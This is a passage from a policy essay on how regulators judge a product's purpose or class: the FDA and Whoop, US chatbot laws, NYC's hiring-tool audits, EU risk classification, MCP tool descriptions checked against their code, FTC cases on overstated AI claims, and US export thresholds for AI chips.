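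As evidence for this, the FDA cited Whoop's website, which had promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the company's statement that higher blood pressure might indicate poor sleep. It also cited the app's display of the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge, which indicated a target range. Whoop had published disclaimers, but the FDA found that they couldn't outweigh the design and evidently weren't working, because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Under the EU's definition of intended purpose, the website would have counted, but the customers' behaviour would have been much harder to use as evidence.

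The FDA also rejected the idea that the feature was low-risk. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension and delay treatment, which could lead to stroke or kidney failure.

Whoop kept the feature running. Whoop's *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* argues that the feature falls under the 2016 exclusion for wellness software, and that the company tells members at sign-up and again in the app not to use it for medical decisions. Whoop also compared the feature with heart-rate variability, which many wearables report without clearance, and said that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. The FDA's letter describes the harm an inaccurate reading could do but reports no test of the feature.

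One of Whoop's pages shows why descriptions were poor evidence here. *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery*, which is undated but seems to come from the period of the dispute, says the membership provides "medical-grade" insights, including the blood pressure feature. A notice at the bottom says the feature is not for medical use.

### Did the feature change, or only the rule?

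The FDA changed its position on 6 January 2026. Under its non-binding guidance *General Wellness* (2026), a product that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product if its maker intends the output solely for wellness. One of the new examples is a wrist-worn band, very similar to Whoop's product, that assesses activity and recovery and reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure.

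The conditions apply to the product's user interface and functions as well as its advertising. The product can't refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, guide treatment, or claim to be "medical grade". If its values look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them, though the FDA said at a later town hall it had no specific requirements for how. The product may suggest seeing a doctor when a reading is unusual, but it can't use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal.

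On 17 June 2026 the FDA closed the case. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites two grounds, the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling. The letter covers the feature only "as modified". According to MedTech Dive, Whoop had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think it was classifying blood pressure clinically. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech, in *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, that the changes were "purely visual" and didn't interfere with the feature's benefits.

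On that account, mostly the rule changed. The product could still estimate blood pressure, the capability the FDA had objected to. In July 2025 the agency considered this too risky for the wellness policy, but six months later it considered the same kind of measurement low-risk. A falsely low reading was still dangerous, although the guidance asks for validated values.

Still, a visual change can affect function in Cummins's sense, because a coloured target range helps a worried user decide whether a number is too high. Moving the boundaries might make this use less common. However, anyone who knows the usual clinical limits can keep comparing their readings with them, and neither the FDA nor Whoop has published evidence on whether people with hypertension stopped using the feature this way. Whoop may also have understated the changes by calling them purely visual, since that description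 helps it reassure subscribers.

The FDA left open whether the feature is a device. Its policy is not to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, and the closeout letter says only that it doesn't intend to enforce the requirements. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) asks whether any measurement is still inherently medical or whether the FDA now cares mainly about claims. I think the difficulty is that the regulation admits every kind of evidence without determining how much weight each kind gets, so the weight given to the same design can change greatly from one year to the next.

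### Chatbots that give emotional support

Neither version of the FDA's general wellness policy deals with chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the new guidance doesn't specifically address AI products, and that the FDA's outside advisers had recently discussed mental-health devices built on generative AI without a clear line between wellness and medicine. In the FDA's general examples, the line depends on what a product claims to do. A product that promises to "manage stress" is a wellness product, but one that promises to help treat an anxiety disorder isn't. Two chatbots could therefore hold identical conversations and be classified differently, unless the FDA also looked at their design and users, as it did with Whoop in 2025.

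Illinois has a stricter rule for therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy here means services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but can't let it talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions.

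The word "improve" could cover many chatbots. But the Act exempts publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy", so a product's description of itself still matters. A company might argue that its "wellness companion" is an interactive self-help resource. The argument would be weaker if the chatbot told users that it was their therapist, since its messages would then purport to offer therapy regardless of the website's wording.

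State attorneys general can also act against a product's marketing. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, two services that let people create and talk to chatbot characters, had misleadingly marketed themselves as mental-health tools. Such an investigation starts from a gap between what a company claims and what its product does, so it is less useful against a company that makes no mental-health claims and lets users find out on their own that its product can offer support.

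California's law can reach that company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the definition applies.

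The legislature excluded three groups of products, and each exclusion relies on different evidence:

- Bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. This depends on actual use.
- Video-game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything else. This depends on capability.
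- Stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship across interactions and aren't likely to provoke emotional responses. This depends largely on propensity.

An earlier version of the bill excluded only customer-service bots, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that even with the longer list of exclusions, it might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. New York's 2025 law is slightly narrower. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, its definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history or start conversations unprompted, which California's doesn't mention.

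### A general assistant that becomes a companion

Suppose a company sells a general assistant for work and study. It remembers past conversations and is friendly, but its advertising never mentions friendship. One user talks to it about her divorce every night for three months.

Under SB 243, the assistant is probably a companion chatbot. It can sustain a relationship across conversations, and her use is good evidence that it can meet social needs. The company might rely on the exclusion for productivity tools, but that covers bots used "only" for the listed purposes, and talking about a divorce isn't one of them. On a strict reading, a few users like her could bring the whole product under the law. A court might hesitate to go that far, because the statute doesn't specify how to measure whether a chatbot can meet social needs, and almost any fluent assistant with a memory might be able to.

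Covering a chatbot unnecessarily burdens its operator less here than it would under the EU's high-risk rules. The operator must publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would be misled. It must also give users it knows to be minors further protection, such as a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

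The same assistant would be harder to classify in Illinois, where the company could point out that it never purported to offer therapy. The FDA could in principle treat the company's knowledge of how people use the product as evidence of intent, but it would still have to connect that use with a disease, and loneliness after a divorce is not a disease.

### How often do people use assistants this way?

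Developers' records, unlike marketing, offer a partial answer to this question. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers on messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. They put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role play. These shares are small, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is more than 300 million.

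Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid personal accounts. An automated tool identified 131,484 of them, or 2.9%, as "affective", a category that included coaching, counselling and relationship advice as well as companionship. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's study counted messages rather than conversations and used different categories. A request for advice on apologising to a sister might count in either study, even if the user doesn't treat the chatbot as a friend.

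The share of messages that are personal doesn't show what share of people send them. If 1,000 people send 100 messages each, 1,900 personal messages could come from 19 people who talk about nothing else, or from 950 people who each send two. The first pattern would worry a regulator more. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern closer to the first, with a small number of users accounting for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. They used automated tools to analyze over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users, although people who agree to a survey may differ from those who don't.

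Usage records are valuable because changing a product's marketing doesn't change them. They could show that customers of a "productivity" assistant regularly confide in it, or do so more often after an update. But the companies hold the records and choose the categories. To protect privacy, researchers generally have software classify the conversations rather than read them, so they can't easily check a doubtful case or find out what happened to the user afterwards. OpenAI's study also excluded users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of training on their chats, and deleted conversations. Those exclusions are reasonable, but they remove teenagers, whom SB 243 gives extra protection, and perhaps some of the most private conversations. Neither company's figures cover apps designed as companions, where the shares are presumably much higher.

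Regulators can demand information that companies don't publish. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require chatbot operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. But the reports can contain only that number and descriptions of the operator's protocols. Without the number of users or conversations, the state won't be able to tell whether a high count means that many users are in distress, that the operator is good at detecting distress, or that the chatbot is popular.

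## How accurate is self-classification?

A company that decides which rules apply to its own AI system can choose wrongly, by mistake or to save money. The EU leaves this decision to providers under the Article 6(3) exemption, but its hiring rules don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record to check yet. New York City has relied on employers' own judgement since July 2023, and students, academics and state auditors have examined the results.

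### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates 10 business days before using it. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), makes employers responsible for meeting these requirements, not the vendors that built the tools. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

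The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reads "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies exclusively on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

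If the firm with the 400 CVs were hiring for a New York office, the law would cover its chatbot, because the recruiter interviews the ten highest scorers without opening the other CVs. Another firm could use the same chatbot, count its score for 30% of the decision and a written test for 40%, and have no obligations under the law. This is a test of function, since it depends on how the firm uses the score. But only the firm can see how much the score counts, so in practice the city learns the tool's function from the employer's own description. A recruiter who looks at both the score and the CV may not know which mattered more.

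### What silence means

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required audits and notices as a job applicant might. Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) trained the students for an hour and gave them up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

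Researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rates were similar among the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, with 14 reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents.

Wright and colleagues found no audit report for 373 employers, about 95% of those they checked, but they say this doesn't show how many broke the law. They call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance and can't tell whether the law required any. An employer with no audit report on its website may not use an automated tool, or may use one that the law doesn't cover. It may also have misjudged the law's scope, never heard of the law, started using a tool before finding an auditor, kept an unfavourable audit private, or posted the report somewhere obscure. A notice may be missing because the employer sent it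 by post or email, which the law allows. From the search alone, anywhere from none to all of the 373 employers could be violators.

Twenty-six employers replied to the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them, a claim nobody outside those companies could check. Of the other three, two supplied an audit, and one said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

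The students found that several employers told applicants they didn't use automated tools, or didn't rely *solely* on them. Not relying solely on a tool isn't enough to escape the law, which also covers a tool whose output outweighs every other criterion, though the employers that gave this reason may have been outside the law for a different one. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool, so it may have complied when it didn't have to.

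The sample mostly reflects employers that hire Cornell graduates into professional jobs, and it was collected only a few months after enforcement began. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search, which probably raised the share with reports. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Some employers had a reason to stay silent even after accepting that the law covered them. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish the results. Publishing a low impact ratio gives a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, while failing to publish costs at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the maximum fine. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below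 0.8, possibly because employers with poor results kept them private.

A longer search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report put the share using applicant tracking software above 98%. The gap between these figures isn't a misclassification rate, because some of that software may only store applications, and some employers may give its rankings little weight. The paper also found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have let their audits lapse or stopped using the tools.

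Even an employer that accepts the law's duties can publish a poor description of its tool. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data were missing for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and half of the men, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% (40/150) to 60% (90/150), and their impact ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 on this deliberately extreme assumption. The figure was 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest. Some audits didn't use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random-number function, so it didn't measure how the tool treats anyone.

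### What the state auditors counted

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

These figures are better evidence about how well the city checks compliance than about how well employers judge whether the law applies to them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had therefore published an audit, and the sample included no employer that hadn't published one because it thought the law didn't apply. The 17 potential violations concerned the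 quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that does audits under this law, so stricter enforcement could bring their firm more work.

The Comptroller counted 17 potential problems among 32 companies, and one company can have several, so the count doesn't show that about half of the companies broke the law. DCWP declined to investigate them all in full and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

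That reply is less convincing because the city has no good way of hearing about violations. According to Hoodline (2026), DCWP received only two complaints about these tools during the audit period. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, three-quarters never reached DCWP, and a city operator told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP's guidance also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, neither of which an applicant is likely to know if the employer sent no notice.

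The department (DCWP) also had little capacity to question an employer's view of its own tool. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner told the City Council that DCWP "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and had received no new resources to address this. The city's technology office had agreed to help, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that DCWP didn't consistently use that help when deciding whether tools were covered.

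Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could act proactively and rarely did.

### What has changed in New York since the audit

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It agreed to fix the complaint process, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Investigators could see what a tool produces in a demonstration and learn from interviews what recruiters do with it, although an employer that knows it is under investigation may describe a more careful process than the one it usually follows. The department refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, which would have been the most direct way to reach employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt.

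WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff. DCWP also has a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, and the law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. But whether a tool meets the definition still depends on how much weight each employer gives its output.

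The city also relies on self-reporting for its own software. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the Comptroller found that the city depends on its agencies to report the AI tools they use and still has no complete inventory of them. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026. By August the city had budgeted for six positions but announced little else about the office's work.

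A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 uses a broader definition. It will cover a tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so a score worth 30% might count even when a written test is worth more. Employers will have fewer ways to argue that they are exempt, but they will still be the first to judge whether the law covers them, and Connecticut won't require a bias audit that outsiders could look for.

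### When experts can't agree on the class

Even honest companies would misclassify some systems, because the rules can be hard to apply. In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 systems that businesses might use. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class, but the class of the other 40% was unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

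appliedAI did the classifying itself, so its results show how often a specialist with no product to sell couldn't reach an answer, not how often developers are wrong. Unclear results were only partly due to the law. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* also lists thin information about some systems as a reason, and notes that the sample is mainly industrial and biased towards Germany and the EU. The analysis was done too early to consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which could have moved some systems out of the high-risk class.

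appliedAI Institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, classified 628 German AI startups by their highest-risk use, with help from a language model and manual checks. It couldn't classify 69 of them (11%), down from 40% in the earlier study, and 25.4% of the rest were high-risk. The final Act may be clearer than the drafts, but the drop isn't a measure of that because the sample and method also changed.

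A developer may also lack the expertise to classify a system correctly. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that only the computer scientists on the research team recognised some systems as high-risk, while only the legal scholar recognised others. A startup whose engineers fill in the form without legal help could unintentionally miss the kind of cases the scholar caught.

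### Checking descriptions against code

Software tools for AI agents offer a more direct comparison, because researchers can read both a tool's description and its code. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A program called an MCP server gives the model a plain-language description of each tool, and the model relies on these descriptions to choose which tool to run. The protocol doesn't require anyone to verify that the descriptions are true.

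*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) divides the resulting errors into two broad kinds. Either the tool's main function differs from its description, or the tool has side effects that the description leaves out. For example, a tool that "reads your calendar" might also send a copy to its developer. The researchers built an automated checker that analyses the structure of the code and then prompts a language model to compare the code with the description. They applied it to 19,200 description-code pairs from 2,214 servers.

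This design avoids the main difficulty in New York because the researchers don't need the developer's cooperation. They can also include tools whose developers believe the descriptions are accurate. Still, the checker can make mistakes, and reading code without running it can miss behaviour that depends on an outside service. The method also wouldn't work for the hiring firm's chatbot. Its ability to rank applicants comes from training and isn't written in the code, and the code can't show whether the recruiter reads the CVs.

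### Descriptions that claim too much

Companies that want to avoid duties have a reason to understate what their systems do, but those looking for customers or investors have a reason to overstate it. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado, a company that sold software for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy without adequate evidence. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, the underlying model's developer had trained it to classify only academic writing. Workado settled, and the order prohibits it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

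The claimed figure might have been reasonable for a narrower task, so a buyer would need to know what text the testers used as well as the score. A regulator that relied on the advertisement would have believed the product had a capability it largely lacked.

The company behind the shopping app Nate allegedly described human work as AI. Its founder raised more than $40 million from investors after saying that the app used AI to complete purchases on shopping websites. In the same month as the Workado complaint, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with fraud. They alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. If that is right, a rule based on the company's description would have covered Nate as an AI shopping agent even though people did almost all of the work.

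These cases came to light because authorities pursued them, so we can't tell from them how common exaggeration is. But together with the New York record, they suggest that the direction of an error depends on who will read the description. An employer that admits its tool is covered has to pay for an audit and may hand evidence to a plaintiff, so it will tend to err by classifying the tool as outside the law. A vendor will tend to overstate what its software does, because telling investors that it does all the work may help raise more money.

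The same vendor can describe its software differently to different audiences. It might advertise on its sales page that the software "finds your best candidates automatically", but write to a customer's lawyers that the scores are one minor input among many. An investigator who finds both descriptions could ask the vendor to demonstrate the software and ask the customer how many low-scoring applicants it interviewed.

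Incentives don't explain every error. An employer that hasn't heard of the law benefits from not knowing about it, but not on purpose. As Wright and colleagues point out, an employer may also comply with a law that doesn't cover it, to be safe or to look better than its competitors, and auditors have a reason to sell employers audits they don't need.

### Why there is no overall error rate

To calculate how often companies classify their systems wrongly, researchers would need a random sample that includes companies claiming to be exempt. They would record each company's own classification, then establish the correct one from evidence the company didn't write. Suppose DCWP chose 200 employers with New York openings and 190 said the law didn't apply. If investigators watched recruiters at work and found that 38 of the 190 were using covered tools, then 20% of the claims to be exempt would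 be wrong. The investigators would also have to check the ten employers that said they were covered, because wrongly claiming to be covered is also an error.

Nobody has published a study like this. In New York, Wright and colleagues studied silent employers but couldn't see their internal practices, while the Comptroller's review of 32 companies included no silent employers. appliedAI classified systems itself but didn't compare its classifications with developers' answers. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) observe that little empirical research examines how practitioners apply the EU's risk classes in real settings.

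An error rate measured under one law also wouldn't apply to another. An employer deciding whether a score outweighs a written test faces a different question from a provider deciding whether its system does only "preparatory" work, and the penalties for a wrong answer differ. Competent experts may disagree about borderline systems, and researchers would have to decide whether to count those cases as errors.

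The EU will have a partial list to sample from, because providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption have to register their systems. New York has no equivalent list of employers that decided they were exempt. But EU providers don't have to register systems they think fall outside the high-risk areas altogether, so the authorities would have to find those some other way.

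## What do export controls measure, and when do they ask about purpose?

American export controls classify AI chips mainly by numbers that someone other than the maker can check, so they avoid most of the difficulty New York's officials have in seeing from outside how much weight an employer gives a score. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that exporters may need a licence to send abroad. Entry 3A090 covers the processors that train and run AI models. Several parts of the rules still depend on purpose, which has mattered more since November 2026, when BIS began to control the rental of these chips as well as their sale.

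### How BIS calculates a chip's class

BIS introduced 3A090 in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the first version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disagreed, but simplified the calculation anyway. Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

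MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in running an AI model. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the "TOPS" or "TFLOPS" figure they print is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

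The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it so that customers couldn't get around the TPP limit by buying a larger number of small, efficient chips. The 2023 version of 3A090 has two parts:

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
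| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Part a is stricter. For part b, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing that let exporters notify the agency of a sale in advance instead of applying for a licence. Neither part covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that isn't designed or marketed for data centres.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming, shows how the calculation works. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion operations per second, but the card reaches that speed only with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts the rate without the shortcut, which is 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half the advertised figure. The TPP is therefore 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285, which is over the limit of 4,800.

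The same calculation for other Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications, gives these results:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Class under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Part a |
| H100, H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Part a |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Part a |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Part a |
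| RTX 4090 D | 588.3 | 4,707 | 7.7 | Not covered, as a gaming card |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered |

### Four redesigns

Nvidia designed four of these products, the A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090 D, so that it could keep selling in China. The 2022 version of the rule covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia cut its data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing speed unchanged and called the result the A800. It then did the same with the newer H100, cutting the transfer rate from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800.

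The cut had some effect, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But it didn't stop Chinese companies from training strong models. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower links.

In October 2023 BIS stopped testing how fast chips exchange data and relied on TPP and density. The A800 and H800 became controlled products, though their hardware had not changed. Nvidia responded with two more designs. The RTX 4090 D has 14,592 active processing cores, compared with the 4090's 16,384, which lowers its TPP by 11% to just under 4,800. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit in part b. That is above part b's other limit of 1,600, but the lower limit applies only at a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20's density is 2.9.

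The H20 has 85% less TPP than the H100, so it is a much worse chip for training, but TPP can be a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. To write each token, a chip typically has to read the model's parameters from memory, which the H20 does at 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 at 3,350. If a model's 70 billion parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 could produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user (3,350 ÷ 70), and an H20 about 57 (4,000 ÷ 70). With many users at once, the H100 would be faster, because calculation speed then matters more.

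In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which affects TPP. In July the government reversed itself and said it would grant licences.

### Were the redesigns evasion?

All four redesigns complied with the law. Nvidia published the specifications, sold the chips openly and met BIS's limits. The hardware changed, so the redesigns weren't relabelling.

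Whether a redesign respected the rule's aim depends on how much of the government's concern it removed. The RTX 4090 D removed very little, because nine of them can do slightly more than eight 4090s. The A800 calculates exactly as fast as the A100, and its slower links matter only when many chips work together. The H20 is Nvidia's best example of a redesign that respected the aim, at least for training. A Chinese developer would need six to seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, and would have to pay for the extra electricity, space and networking. But a company that wanted to serve a chatbot to millions of people lost much less.

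Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI work in China, she would control the new chip "the very next day". She was accepting that the redesigned chip would be legal until the rule changed. But chip makers spend years and large sums on a product, and they can't plan around a limit that moves whenever someone meets it. The regulator, BIS, was mostly at fault in the A800's case because it had chosen a second test that a maker could fail cheaply and on purpose.

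### A laboratory checks the exporter's numbers

By January 2026 the government was willing to consider allowing the sale to China of a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau (BIS) would refuse such sales. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's specifications give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,919, less than half a per cent under the limit. AMD was already selling the MI325X and hadn't redesigned it to meet the limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits to include existing products.

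The policy also discourages designing a chip only for China. Exports of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what its American customers have received, measured in total TPP, so a product with no American sales has an allowance of zero. The applicant must also explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch or earlier shipments, which would alert the government to a quiet redesign.

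Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. It chooses a representative sample from the batch and checks TPP, total memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory packaged with the processor. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

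BIS has also made it harder to hide memory bandwidth under another name. All traffic between the processor and its memory chips must count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, wherever the memory is. But this policy caps only memory bandwidth, so a designer could in principle move some memory to the far side of an interconnect and report that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, though the laboratory's report would still include it.

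No other scheme described so far has such a direct check on a company's description of its product. The laboratory tests the product itself, doesn't need to know what anyone intends, and should get the same answer as any other competent laboratory. But the H200's specifications were public and thousands of American customers already owned one, so a false figure would have been easy to notice without the test. An application's claims about people are more doubtful. The exporter has to confirm that the chips aren't for military use, describe how the customer will screen remote users, and list any remote users connected with China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Much of that information comes from the customer, and the laboratory tests none of it. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

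### Where purpose comes back in

The RTX 4090 D falls outside 3A090 only because it is a gaming card. Its density of 7.7 is well above the threshold of 5.92, so even with the eleven per cent cut in performance, the same chip would fall under part a if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres.

Under the phrase "designed or marketed", either a chip's design or its marketing can bring it under the rule. Removing the words "data centre" from a brochure wouldn't exempt a card whose cooling and fast links make sense only in a server. The test is therefore closer to the FDA's use of a product's design as evidence than to the EU's reliance on documents. But it doesn't cover what customers do. The licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers prohibits their use in data centres, much like a line in a chatbot's terms forbidding recruitment, yet workshops in China have refitted RTX 4090s with coolers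 suited to servers.

Chip factories make what other companies have designed and may know little about where it will end up. In October 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip matching one it had made for Sophgo turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which the US has blacklisted. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which was meant to help factories and packaging companies comply with export controls.

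That rule reverses the burden of proof. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an advanced logic chip is presumed to fall under part a of 3A090, and to be designed or marketed for data centres, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer or the factory can overcome the presumption. One way to overcome it was to show that the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. A designer's assurance that the chip was for phones or cryptocurrency wasn't enough. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the options for overcoming the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. A factory can check a transistor count or a company's headquarters more reliably than it can judge a designer's intentions.

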